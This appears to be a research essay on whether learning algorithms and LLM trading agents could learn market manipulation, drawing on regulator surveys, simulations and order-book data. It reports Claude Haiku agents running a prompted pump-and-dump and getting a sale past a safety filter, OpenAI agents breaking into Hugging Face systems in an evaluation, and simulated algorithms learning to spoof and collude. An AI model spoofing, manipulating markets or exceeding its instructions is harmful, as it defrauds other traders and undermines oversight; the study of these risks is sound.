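In September 2023, the AFM looked at machine learning at Dutch proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. Its 2026 study cites that work as showing that machine learning had become widespread in algorithmic trading. The models combined signals from many assets to predict short-term price movements. The AFM describes this as a shift towards systems that learn in real time, but its description doesn't establish that the models chose orders as well as predicting prices. The AFM also cites a 2024 survey of investment managers by the consultancy Mercer, which is even less relevant to whether models choose orders. The survey found that 43% used AI to bring sources such as news, social media or satellite images into their models.

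The AFM says that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread, though it gives no figure, and that human approval is typically still required. It adds that agents have to reach exchanges through brokers and other intermediaries, who can refuse or cut off access.

The newest figures come from Britain. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published their fourth survey of AI in financial services on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the sample and the questions had changed since the 2024 survey, when the figure was 75%, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 firms that completed the full survey. Among those firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter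 gives the figures for greater freedom:

| What the firm allows its agents to do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

These figures cover agents of every kind, including ones that write code or answer customers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to make high-impact decisions, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, even counting planned uses. If that percentage also refers to the 105 firms, it means ten firms at most.

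Autonomous trading by AI agents was rare among the British firms that answered. That is good evidence that LLM agents don't yet do much of the trading in London, but it's weaker evidence about manipulation, because the survey counted firms rather than orders. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents would hardly matter to an exchange if they were a small insurer and a wealth manager, but they could matter a great deal if they were large market makers. AI use was also concentrated, with the ten biggest users having 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those the firms considered highly material.

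The word "agent" is also ambiguous. A firm that thinks of agents as chatbots with tools might well leave out an execution algorithm that it trained by reinforcement learning, though such an algorithm would be much more like Byrd's spoofer than most of the agents in the survey are. The levels of autonomy also describe how much a firm lets an agent do, not whether the agent learns from its own orders. An algorithm operating "within defined restrictions" could still be free to place and cancel bids all day, as Byrd's learner was with its six permitted actions.

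Other surveys give different totals because their respondents and questions differ. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. The figure isn't specific to trading, so the gap between 52% and 80% doesn't show how many algorithms send orders.

The British survey offers some support for the worry that firms' systems are too alike. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest suppliers of AI models accounted for 54% of reported supplier relationships, and Dou and colleagues expect collusion to be easier when trading systems share a foundation. However, the largest share of reported AI use was in operations and IT, so we can't tell from the 54% figure whether firms that buy from the same suppliers also have similar trading strategies.

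St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported on 20 November that human traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They know their trading desks, but they also have an interest in agents not replacing them. Relationships matter most where dealers negotiate with clients. Spoofing takes place in anonymous order books, where traders don't know who is on the other side and programs have traded for years.

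### What a confirmed case would need

The AFM describes no confirmed case of autonomous manipulation. Its main example of false information moving a real market is a post on X in April 2025. An account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 share index swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then lost that gain. The AFM thinks trading models reacted to the rumour and amplified it, but it doesn't suggest that an algorithm wrote the post. The enforcement action it mentions, brought by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, concerns people's misleading claims about a company's use of AI.

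To confirm a case of learned manipulation, someone would have to show that the orders profitably misled other traders, that a learning system chose them, and that nobody at the firm had designed or asked for the strategy. Suspicious orders alone would be evidence for only part of this. A firm that found its algorithm spoofing would probably hold most of the remaining evidence, and it would have good reason to switch the algorithm off quietly.

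A duty to report would change that incentive. On 19 October 2026, the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, set out the regulator's approach to AI. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its existing rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. An algorithm that its owner caught spoofing in a trial sounds like a near-miss, but a firm might not judge it significant, particularly if the algorithm had made a profit and no client had complained.

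### Acting before anyone knows the rate

Some precautions make sense under almost any estimate of how common manipulation is. The AFM wants firms to remain fully answerable for what their systems do, however complex the systems are. It proposes that every agent able to send or cancel orders should have a named person or company responsible for it, and that any agent it creates should inherit the same regulatory status. It also wants firms to document retraining and show that safeguards still work afterwards. Even if autonomous manipulation turns out to be very rare, these rules would still help when an algorithm malfunctions in more ordinary ways.

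European supervisors already have a rule they could use without deciding whether software can have intent. The AFM points to Article 5(4) of a technical standard known as RTS 6, under which trading algorithms should not behave in an unintended manner. If an algorithm spoofed without its owner wanting it to, she could deny intending to manipulate anyone, but that denial would suggest a breach of this rule.

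Banning firms from using learning algorithms would be much harder to justify, because it would give up the expected benefits to prevent a harm that nobody has measured. The AFM expects better models to let market makers quote tighter spreads, and it expects self-learning execution algorithms to get better prices for large investors such as pension funds.

Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These could limit a crash, but they would do little about manipulation. A spoofer who moves quotes by a cent or two would never trigger one, and neither would market makers who collude to keep their spreads wide. The AFM notes that collusion can appear to promote stability in the short term.

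British officials also differ on how far they think the present rules can cover AI trading. Breeden said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that better accountability rules may be needed. According to Legal 500, Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, told MPs in October that its priority was to make full use of its existing powers. The FCA was not yet asking for new ones.

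Supervisors are better placed than anyone else to reduce the uncertainty they describe, which weakens their position. When MPs accused the Bank of waiting to see, it replied that it was running simulations and scenarios. More simulations can show which designs are dangerous, but not which ones firms use. The AFM has already studied the Dutch proprietary trading firms, and it could ask them whether their models choose orders, whether the models keep learning while trading, and what they are rewarded for. Academics without access to those firms have good reason to withhold judgement on how common the risky designs are, but supervisors who haven't asked have less reason to do so.

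## Whether manipulation can be learned outside a simulator

Even if a firm lets a learning algorithm choose its own orders, the algorithm can't learn to manipulate without enough experience. Getting that experience on an exchange takes trading time and loses real money, and some kinds of manipulation would take far more time and money to learn than any firm has.

### How long live learning would take

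The collusion experiments needed the most experience. In the March 2025 version of their first study, Dou and colleagues report that the speculators took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on their strategies. American stock exchanges open for 6.5 hours a day on about 252 days a year, so the same number of periods in live trading would take this long:

| Time per decision | 20 million periods | 50 billion periods |
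|---|---|---|
| One millisecond | Under a day | 8.5 years |
| One second | 3.4 years | 8,500 years |
| One minute | 200 years | 500,000 years |

Learning from live trading would take longer than the one day in the first row. A fast algorithm can easily send an order every millisecond, but each simulated period also brings a new, independent value for the asset, and a real share's value doesn't change that often. Latency races, which are bursts of nearly simultaneous orders responding to the same signal, give a rough idea of how often fast traders receive new information. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) cites an estimate of about one race per minute in each stock, which corresponds to the bottom row. A firm could learn faster by pooling its experience from many stocks. With 500 stocks, 20 million races would take about five months,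 provided that the same rivals were learning alongside it in most of those stocks.

A live learner would also get worse information. In the simulation, the asset's true value is revealed in every period, so each order's profit can be calculated immediately. Someone who buys a real share finds out what she made only when she sells it, and by then many other things have moved the price. Her rivals may also have changed their software, whereas the rules of the simulated market stay the same for all 50 billion periods.

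The speculators spend much of the simulated time experimenting. In the baseline settings, each one places 20 million random orders, about 1.33 million for each of its 15 order sizes. A firm could choose a shorter schedule than the researchers did. But the 15 sizes already lie close to the competitive and cartel amounts, and an algorithm learning in a live market would first have to find that range.

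This nearly rules out table-based algorithms learning price-trigger collusion from scratch on an exchange, but it is a much weaker argument against algorithms learning to spoof. Byrd's learner trained for only ten simulated days, and Tsaknaki and colleagues' learner made about 10,500 trades, which would take 27 trading days at one a minute. Both learners faced simple problems, with few inputs and no rival that was also learning.

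The traders that Byrd's learner deceived were also very responsive to false orders. If spoofing gained a tenth as much relative to the random variation in profits, a learner would statistically need roughly a hundred times as many trials to detect the gain, so ten trading days would become about four years. The time it takes to learn spoofing therefore depends on how strongly and how regularly other traders react to false orders, and in a simulator the researcher decides both.

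### Why recorded prices teach the wrong lesson

A firm can avoid experimenting with real money by training its algorithm on recorded data, but the algorithm then never sees how the market reacts to its orders. Mizuta noted this problem with backtesting, and *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) rejects the simple replay of historical data for the same reason.

Suppose the recording shows a midpoint of $100.00 for the next second. The learner bids for 2,000 shares at $99.98, but the midpoint stays at $100.00 because it was set by orders placed last year. The learner then cancels, having paid the message charges and gained nothing. After enough repetitions, its table will rank large false bids below doing nothing, even if they would work well on the live exchange. Training this way happens to give a firm some protection against its algorithm learning to spoof, but the firm loses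 that protection if the algorithm keeps learning after it goes live.

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* instead replayed recorded orders through a simulated exchange. A learner can change prices in this setup by using up the shares on offer, but the recorded traders can't react to those changes, which can create profits that wouldn't exist in a real market.

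For example, a thin order book might have 100 shares on offer at $100.01 and nothing else below $100.05. The learner buys the 100 shares and offers them at $100.04. A recorded order to buy 100 shares at any price then arrives. The buyer originally paid $100.01, but in the replay pays the learner $100.04, however often the learner repeats this. A real buyer might have noticed the higher price and waited. In the experiment with misleading posts, nearly all the extra profit came from replayed orders, so an effect like this could account for some of it.

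### Simulators that react, and how researchers judge them

In an interactive simulator, the other traders are programs that respond to what happens. A large bid can therefore change what they do next, but only if their programmer wrote a rule that takes such bids into account. ABIDES (Agent-Based Interactive Discrete Event Simulation) is a widely used interactive simulator. Its exchange is modelled on Nasdaq, and the trading programs have to send it messages to see the order book or place an order. ABIDES delays these messages to imitate computing and network time.

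Vyetrenko and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are typically written by hand from common sense. They are hard to check against reality because public data don't usually show which trader sent which order. Without that information, researchers can't find out how easily their simulated traders should be fooled, just as outsiders can't find manipulative algorithms.

Researchers instead judge a simulator by its "stylized facts", statistical patterns that recur across real markets. For example, large daily price changes are more common than a bell curve would predict, and volatile periods cluster. Price changes more than about 20 minutes apart are almost uncorrelated. Vyetrenko and colleagues compiled a catalogue of these patterns and tested two populations of ABIDES traders against it. The more varied population resembled real markets more closely, but significant discrepancies remained.

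A perfect score wouldn't show that spoofing works in real markets either. Vyetrenko and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which traders who placed orders at random, without looking at the order book, reproduced realistic spreads and price impact. Spoofing can't fool such traders, so a simulated market can pass many of the usual tests whether or not spoofing is profitable in it.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) added one learning agent to a replay of Nasdaq orders, and the realism scores hardly moved. The paper concluded that scoring the simulation was equivalent to scoring the recorded data. A replay can thus look realistic even though the recorded orders don't respond to the agent's. *Learning to simulate realistic limit order book markets from data* (2022) treats realism and responsiveness (how a simulated market reacts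 to new orders) as separate properties.

Newer simulators use data to estimate how the market reacts to a trader's orders. Noble and colleagues used two years of records for four American stocks, including Pfizer, to estimate how likely each type of event is in each state of the order book. They also fixed a flaw in an older model, in which the market stopped responding to a large purchase as soon as it was complete. In their version, the price climbs during the purchase, more slowly as it goes on, and partly falls back afterwards. They point out that a simulator overstates profits and understates risk if it leaves out its user's effect on the market.

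This is a big improvement for testing ordinary strategies, but it doesn't settle how traders respond to deception. The simulator describes the book by the spread and by the imbalance between the best bid and the best ask:

$$\text{Imb} = \frac{q_b - q_a}{q_b + q_a}$$

Here $q_b$ is the number of shares wanted at the best bid and $q_a$ the number on offer at the best ask. With 100 on each side, the imbalance is zero. If a spoofer adds 500 shares to the best bid, the imbalance becomes 500/700, or 0.71. The simulator then draws the next event using the frequencies observed in the real stock when its book had that imbalance. Most of those books presumably contained bids from people who wanted to buy. So the simulated market responds to the false bid as it would to a genuine one, and the response doesn't weaken however often the bid disappears. If the spoofer bids one cent lower, the imbalance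 stays at zero and the market doesn't respond.

Whether or not an algorithm learned to spoof in this simulator, the result would not be good evidence of how traders in Pfizer stock respond to a bid that is repeatedly cancelled. Letting the simulated traders learn from their losses could improve the simulator. Vyetrenko and colleagues suggest that simulated traders might need to adapt for their collective behaviour to be realistic.

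To test transfer directly, researchers would train a strategy in a simulator, stop its learning, and compare the simulated market's reaction to its orders with the reaction on a real exchange. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose experiments all ran in ABIDES, leaves this test to future work. According to the paper, a developer would first need a simulator that closely matches the spreads, volatility and returns of the particular asset. A firm could run the test with small orders from an honest strategy, but running a spoofing strategy on a live exchange would probably be illegal.

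### Faster learners try fewer things

A firm could also use an algorithm that needs less experience. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models in a pricing game and in a trading market similar to the one Dou and colleagues built. The models saw about 100,000 periods, or a little over four trading days at one decision a second.

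The language models saved this time partly by not trying everything. In one version of the pricing game, the rival kept undercutting the model unless the model answered with a costly price war. The war would have paid off, but the models only learned to match the rival's cuts. In each of nine training runs, the model answered roughly 40,000 cuts and started a war only 5 to 23 times, too rarely to learn from it. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience, they discovered it in only one of 50 runs.

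Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a war and trained the model as though it had chosen the war itself. This time the model learned to use the war in all four runs, though in three of them it did so only in situations like those where the researchers had inserted one. So the models could learn the tactic but hardly ever tried it on their own.

This weakens the argument that ordinary profit-seeking will lead any good learner to manipulation. A table-based learner may find a strange sequence of orders through repetition, but it needs an enormous number of trials. A language model can learn in days, but it mostly refines what it was already inclined to do, so how quickly it would learn to spoof depends on whether it is already inclined to place a large bid and cancel it.

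### Language models that already know the tactics

The training data of language models probably includes descriptions of spoofing and of pump-and-dump schemes, in which people talk up an asset and then sell it. In the experiment with misleading posts, the small Llama model wrote posts accusing unnamed sellers of trying to "pump and dump", though it had no information that its posts served a trading strategy. A model that has learned the method from text doesn't have to discover it through millions of random orders, but it would still have to choose to use it without anyone asking.

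Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 on a virtual exchange where they could trade, send messages and launch their own tokens. In one run, the agents coordinated in private, promoted a token called MOON in public, and attracted a follower. A safety filter blocked several attempts by the token's creator to sell. It later let a request through, and the creator's holding changed in the same round. The agents did this within 72 rounds, with no training on the exchange.

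However, Li and colleagues had assigned the roles in the prompts. They instructed one agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and they prompted the small investors to trust confident messages. They say they did not test whether a model would invent the tactic unprompted. By the definition used here, this was manipulation that a person requested. It shows that a language model can work out the details of such a scheme, choosing the words, the timing and the orders, once someone asks for it.

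Tran and Yu told untrained models only to maximize profit and never mentioned competition, collusion or punishment. They then ran a deviation test like the one Dou and colleagues used. None of these models punished the deviation, and they earned no more than they would have under competition. Models instructed to punish did so, which shows that the test could detect punishment.

The same experiments show that traders can look like a cartel just because they don't adjust their orders to the amount of noise trading. In this market, two competing traders each order 0.71 units per unit of the asset's value, and two cartel members each order 0.53. If the volume of noise trading doubles, those amounts rise to 1.41 and 1.06. Two traders who always order 1 unit per unit of value would therefore look highly competitive in the first case and slightly more collusive than a cartel in the second. Most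 of the models that didn't reason before answering barely adjusted their orders to the noise, so how collusive they looked depended more on the noise level than on how they traded.

The models' messages were also a poor guide to their behavior. Pairs of Qwen3-8B traders proposed acting together in about 80% of the messages they exchanged, but when one trader stopped cooperating, the other didn't respond. In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the only untrained model that answered a rival's price cut strongly enough to count as punishment, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

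These results also cast some doubt on the earlier pricing experiments by Fish and co-authors, who interpreted a link between a firm's price and its rival's previous price as a sign of punishment. Tran and Yu found the same link with a model whose goal covered only the current period, so punishing a rival would not have served that goal.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studied language models acting as sellers in a simulated auction where buyers and sellers both post prices. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), sellers that could talk to each other colluded more, and how much they colluded also depended on the model and on instructions about urgency or oversight. Colluding through conversation is closer to ordinary price-fixing than to tacit collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices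 approached the competitive level less reliably in markets of language models than in markets of people, but it treats collusion as only one of several possible reasons.

The evidence so far suggests that current language models can carry out manipulation on request but don't readily punish rivals or form cartels unprompted. We can infer very little from it about whether they would spoof, because the trading market in Tran and Yu's experiments has no standing orders to cancel. Tran and Yu also didn't test frontier models that use software tools, and they warn against reading their findings as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe.

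In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the evaluation group METR reported in August. The securities lawyer Joe Hall (2026) wrote in September that he had earlier treated manipulation that no human designed as a hypothetical. The break-in is evidence that capable agents may go beyond their instructions, but not that they can manipulate markets for profit. Profitable manipulation also depends on other traders reacting in the right way and on the gain exceeding the costs.

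### Trials with real money

Language models have already traded with real money, but they had little scope for manipulation. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a contest that gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human intervention. Four of the six lost money in the first season, in October and November 2025, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. GPT-5 finished with $4,126 and the winner, Qwen3 Max, with $12,231. Accounts of that size could hardly move the price of a heavily traded contract, so the models had little chance to profit from their own price impact.

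*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* also analyses 2,627 positions taken by four other agents, but only 483 involved real orders. The rest were simulated trades at live prices. These have the same weakness as recorded data, because orders that never reach the exchange can't influence other traders.

The largest trial ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts in which copies of one Qwen model traded twelve newly created tokens with their users' cryptocurrency. The agents made 7.5 million decisions in total, or about 2,100 each. Even the total is well below the 20 million periods that the fastest simulated speculator needed, so if any of these agents manipulated prices, the strategy almost certainly came from its training text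 or its user rather than from trial and error.

The agents couldn't have spoofed, because each could only buy, sell or wait, and the tokens traded in pools that set prices by formula instead of in an order book. Trade-based manipulation was possible but expensive, because a 2.3% fee on each trade meant the price had to rise almost 5% before a buyer could sell at a profit.

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token, FEET, within one hour. The agents all ran the same model and chose from the same twelve tokens, which may be enough to make them buy together without any plan, even though a chart of the rush could easily look like the first half of a pump-and-dump. Even if an agent had deliberately started the rush, it might have been following its user's instructions. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier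 paper on the same event, explains that users configured the agents and that the agents alone carried out the trades.

Only 16.2% of these agents' accounts ended in profit. A later group of agents from the same developers, which traded mostly with pretend money at live prices, won 41% of its trades, against 50% for a comparable sample of retail traders. *When Agents Trade* (2025), another live benchmark, reports that such agents can trade profitably, though no single model did best across all assets. Poor results give little reason to think that an agent had found a reliable way to manipulate anyone, though they don't prove that it never tried.

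The later group also showed how easily other people might lead such agents. Each agent saw a list of nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. Barton and colleagues found that 46.5% of new positions were in contracts on the list, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. The agents picked the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which wasn't listed among the gainers. Anyone who could push a small token into the top three gainers might therefore attract many automated buyers. For now, the risk that people will exploit language models to manipulate markets may be greater than the risk that the models will manipulate markets themselves.

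## Whether real order books reward manipulation

Even with enough experience, an algorithm will learn to manipulate only if manipulation is profitable. On an exchange, that depends on how other traders respond to an order and how much of the gain is left after costs.

### When a round trip makes money

Suppose that buying 1,000 shares raises a price steadily from $100.00 to $100.10, and that selling them lowers it by the same amount. The buyer pays an average of $100.05 a share. If she then sells everything, she gets an average of $100.05 back, so she earns nothing before costs. Now suppose that positive-feedback investors notice the rise and their buying adds another six cents before she sells. Her sales lower the price from $100.16 to $100.06, so she gets an average of $100.11 a share and makes $60 before costs.

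With a two-cent spread, she loses a cent per share each way, or $20 in total. If the exchange also charges 0.3 cents per share each way, she pays another $6 and keeps $34. She makes money only if her followers add more than 2.6 cents to the price, and she loses $26 if nobody follows.

Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl worked out in 2004 when a trader can profit from price impact alone, without any followers. If trades move the price permanently, and by the same rule at all times, a trader can profit on average unless the impact is proportional to the size of the trade. The trader does this by splitting one side of a round trip into small orders and doing the other side in one block. Tsaknaki and colleagues deliberately chose a price formula that breaks the proportionality condition, so their learner had an opportunity that a market with proportional impact would not offer.

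The followers in the example can be acting rationally. In a 1992 model, Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale showed that a speculator who knows nothing about a company can profit from real trades, because other investors can't distinguish her from a buyer with good news. Suppose three out of four large buyers know something that makes the share worth eight cents more. Other investors can then reasonably pay six cents more after any large purchase, and the fourth buyer, who knows nothing, can sell at that price. This also limits how common manipulation can become. If half of all large buyers were manipulators, a large purchase would justify paying only four cents more.

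### Spoofing needs an audience

Unlike a real purchase, a false bid takes no shares off the market, so it makes money only if other traders read the order book and act on it. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, show this with two kinds of simulated trader. "Zero intelligence" traders ignore the order book, so a spoofer can't mislead them. "Heuristic belief learning" traders use it to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, then choose the price with the best expected gain. A large false bid leads them to estimate that sellers can ask for more, so they raise their own prices.

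Wang and Wellman also examined which strategies the traders would choose. Reading the order book was often worthwhile when there was no spoofer. Fewer traders read it when a spoofer was present, but some still did in most of the simulated markets, because the book remained useful despite the false orders. This partly answers the objection that simulated victims never adapt. However, the traders could choose only among a few fixed strategies and could not learn to recognise the spoofer's orders.

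Real traders respond to the order book. In *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) reports that orders for the immediate purchase of Apple shares arrived about 0.06 times a second when the book was tilted towards sellers and 0.53 times a second when it was tilted towards buyers. The orders were smaller when the book was tilted towards buyers, but traders still bought almost four times as many shares per second. He also cites an AFM survey, which found that trading algorithms use between 100 and 1,000 inputs and that the tilt of the book is a key one. An algorithm with hundreds of other inputs may be harder to fool than one that uses only the tilt.

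### A market maker with stock to sell

In *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) ask which order books would lead a learning market maker to manipulate them. García Arenas's Oxford thesis contains the latest version of their model.

The market maker acts at regular intervals, such as every half-second. She knows how much stock she holds, $q$, which is negative if she owes shares. She also knows whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The book is buy-heavy when the best bid is for more than twice as many shares as the best ask, and sell-heavy in the reverse case.

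She can do seven things: post a small bid or a small offer at the best price, post a large bid or a large offer there, buy or sell one unit immediately, or do nothing. Any order that hasn't traded by the end of the interval is withdrawn. Her reward for each interval is

$$u = Y - \alpha q^2$$

where $Y$ is the change in her wealth and $q$ is her stock at the end of the interval. The number $\alpha$ measures how much she dislikes holding stock. On average, a posted order that trades earns her half the spread, while buying or selling immediately costs her half the spread.

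García Arenas uses the term "quote-based manipulation" for a sequence in which a market maker with stock to sell posts a large bid, the book becomes buy-heavy, and she then posts an offer to sell. If she is short of stock, she posts a large offer, the book becomes sell-heavy, and she then posts a bid to buy. No single action counts as manipulation under this definition.

Let $p^a$ be the probability that an offer to sell trades within one interval, and $p^b$ the same probability for a bid. The subscripts $BH$, $N$ and $SH$ stand for a buy-heavy, neutral and sell-heavy book. If the following conditions hold, the best strategy includes manipulation for some range of $\alpha$.

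| Condition | In words | Apple, half-second intervals |
|---|---|---|
| $p^a_{SH} < p^a_N < p^a_{BH}$ | Offers trade more easily as the book tilts towards buyers | 4.5%, 5.8%, 9.3% |
| $p^b_{SH} > p^b_N > p^b_{BH}$ | Bids trade more easily as the book tilts towards sellers | 11.2%, 7.0%, 5.2% |
| C1: $p^b_{BH} < p^a_{BH}$ | In a buy-heavy book, offers trade more easily than bids | 5.2% < 9.3% |
| C2: $p^a_{SH} < p^b_{SH}$ | In a sell-heavy book, bids trade more easily than offers | 4.5% < 11.2% |
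| C3: $1-\kappa > p_{BH \mid \omega}$, with $\kappa/2$ below $p_{N \mid \omega}$ and $p_{SH \mid \omega}$ | A large bid makes a buy-heavy book more likely at the next step, and the other two states less likely | Depends on $\kappa$ |
| C4: $p^a_{BH} \approx p^b_{SH}$ | The two highest probabilities are close together | 9.3% and 11.2% |

In C3, $\omega$ is the current state of the book, $p_{BH \mid \omega}$ is the usual chance that it will be buy-heavy at the next step, and $\kappa$ is the chance that a large bid fails to make it buy-heavy. The same must hold in reverse for large offers. How close the two probabilities in C4 must be depends on how often the book changes state by itself. C4 mainly helps determine whether manipulation also starts from a neutral book. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a book that fails one could still reward manipulation.

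To see why manipulation can pay, suppose the market maker wants to sell one unit of Apple stock in a sell-heavy book. If she offers it now, it has a 4.5 per cent chance of selling in the next half-second. If she first posts a large bid and the book becomes buy-heavy, her next offer has a 9.3 per cent chance. But the large bid may trade first, leaving her with two units to sell.

Whether she accepts that risk depends on $\alpha$. Holding two units instead of one raises the penalty from $\alpha$ to $4\alpha$ per interval. In a book that stays buy-heavy, the extra unit takes about 11 intervals to sell, so it costs her roughly $33\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.00001, that is 0.03 cents, far less than the spread of about 1.2 cents she earns by buying and reselling the unit. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, the cost is 3.3 cents, which is more than the spread. García Arenas proves that a market maker who is sufficiently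 averse to holding stock never manipulates. Manipulation also disappears for any market maker as the spread shrinks to zero, because selling immediately then costs almost nothing.

The firm therefore partly controls whether its algorithm manipulates, though it may not know this. If it raises its tolerance for inventory to earn more from ordinary market making, it may also make manipulation the algorithm's best strategy.

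### What the Nasdaq data can establish

García Arenas tested the conditions with Nasdaq data from April 2023 on Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, leaving out the first and last 15 minutes of each day. He estimated the probabilities by placing imaginary one-unit orders at the back of the real queues and checking whether they would have traded within five seconds, one second and half a second. C1 and C2 held in all 18 combinations of stock and interval, and C4 held in all except Microsoft at half a second.

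The data support the conclusion that some conditions for profitable manipulation are present in Nasdaq's order book, but not his stronger conclusion that algorithms "will learn to manipulate" it. He calculated the best strategy from the estimated probabilities and assumed that the market maker's algorithm would find it. He did not look for manipulative orders in the records or train an algorithm on a live exchange. His result is still at the second of the five levels of feasibility, a calculation under stated assumptions, although several of the inputs come from real data.

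C1 and C2 are also easy to meet. They require only that selling is easier when buyers outnumber sellers, and that buying is easier when sellers outnumber buyers. Any actively traded stock probably meets both.

C3 is the demanding condition because it concerns what happens after a false order. For most of the stocks, García Arenas finds that it holds for $\kappa$ up to a limit between 0.2 and 0.5. For Cisco and Intel the limit is between 0.04 and 0.2, so a large order would have to tilt the book at least 80 per cent of the time. These figures give the success rate a manipulator needs, but the data contain no estimate of the rate she would achieve.

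The timing makes this harder because the large bid is gone before the market maker posts her offer, so the book stays tilted only if other traders have added bids. The average Apple book had roughly 600 shares on each side and would need about 600 more at the best bid to become buy-heavy. According to García Arenas's averages, when the book is buy-heavy, other traders post about 230 shares of new bids in half a second and cancel about 210. By this rough calculation, they would replace only a small part of the false bid. Averages don't show bursts of activity, though, and purchases can also tilt the book by using up the shares on offer, so C3 may sometimes hold anyway. A real spoofer has an easier task, since she can leave the false bid in place while her offer waits to be filled.

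The probabilities share a weakness with Noble and colleagues' simulator. Most of the buy-heavy order books used to estimate them presumably reflected genuine demand, and García Arenas acknowledges that the probabilities may change as traders adapt.

In his simulations, they would have plenty of reason to adapt. Two market-making algorithms that had each learned alone in Amazon's order book and started with no stock averaged 31 and 33 manipulative sequences in 50 half-second steps. A trader who lost money to more than one false order a second would probably notice. When the two algorithms learned together, they coordinated. Either both profited from each other's false orders, or one mostly left the manipulation to the other.

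The model also makes false orders unusually safe. At most one unit of a large order can trade, so a large bid has the same immediate payoff as a small one and differs only in its ability to tilt the book. García Arenas argues that an honest market maker would therefore have no reason to use it. This makes manipulation easy to identify, but it also means that the available actions include one that is useful only for manipulation. Manipulation still occurred when he allowed two units to trade, and in versions with a fixed end to trading, a trend in the stock's value, or three price levels.

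He also found that the market maker sometimes wants her large bid to trade. If she is very tolerant of inventory, she is happy to buy a unit and quickly resell it in the tilted book. If she is less tolerant, she hopes the bid won't trade, and García Arenas calls only this second case spoofing. The 2023 version, *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, called both cases spoofing. The distinction matters in law because a trader who would welcome a trade on her bid can plausibly deny that she intended to cancel it, even though she made it large to mislead others.

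### False orders further from the best price

A bid at the best price is the next to trade when a seller arrives, so placing one there is risky for a trader who doesn't want it filled. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) studied orders placed further away, using data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. They trained a neural network to predict how the midpoint would move after recent orders, given each order's size and distance from the best price. For each large order, they calculated what a hypothetical spoofer could expect to gain from the predicted movement, after fees.

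The expected gain was positive for 31 per cent of 8.6 million large orders, or about 2.7 million. This figure counts opportunities for manipulation. The data don't identify traders, and a genuine investor's large bid can move the price just as a spoofer's can, so the calculation can't show how many of the 2.7 million orders, if any, were spoofs.

The suspicious orders were mostly deep in the book, so Fabre and Challet argue that models restricted to the best prices, such as García Arenas's, are inadequate. García Arenas expects that counting a second price level would change his numbers but not their ranking. Even if he is right, an order's distance from the best price affects the spoofer's risk. If traders react to large bids several cents below the market, she can influence them with little chance of having to buy anything, and spoofing is more profitable than his model implies.

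Human spoofers in Korea seem to have found the same thing. Lee and colleagues (2013) had Korea Exchange records that identified accounts, so they could follow the same trader's false and real orders. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang report in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* that Lee and colleagues defined a spoofing order as one at least six price steps from the market and at least twice the previous day's average order size. Such orders rarely traded, but they moved prices and earned the spoofers "substantial extra profits". Spoofers tended to target volatile, low-priced shares in small companies with less transparent management.

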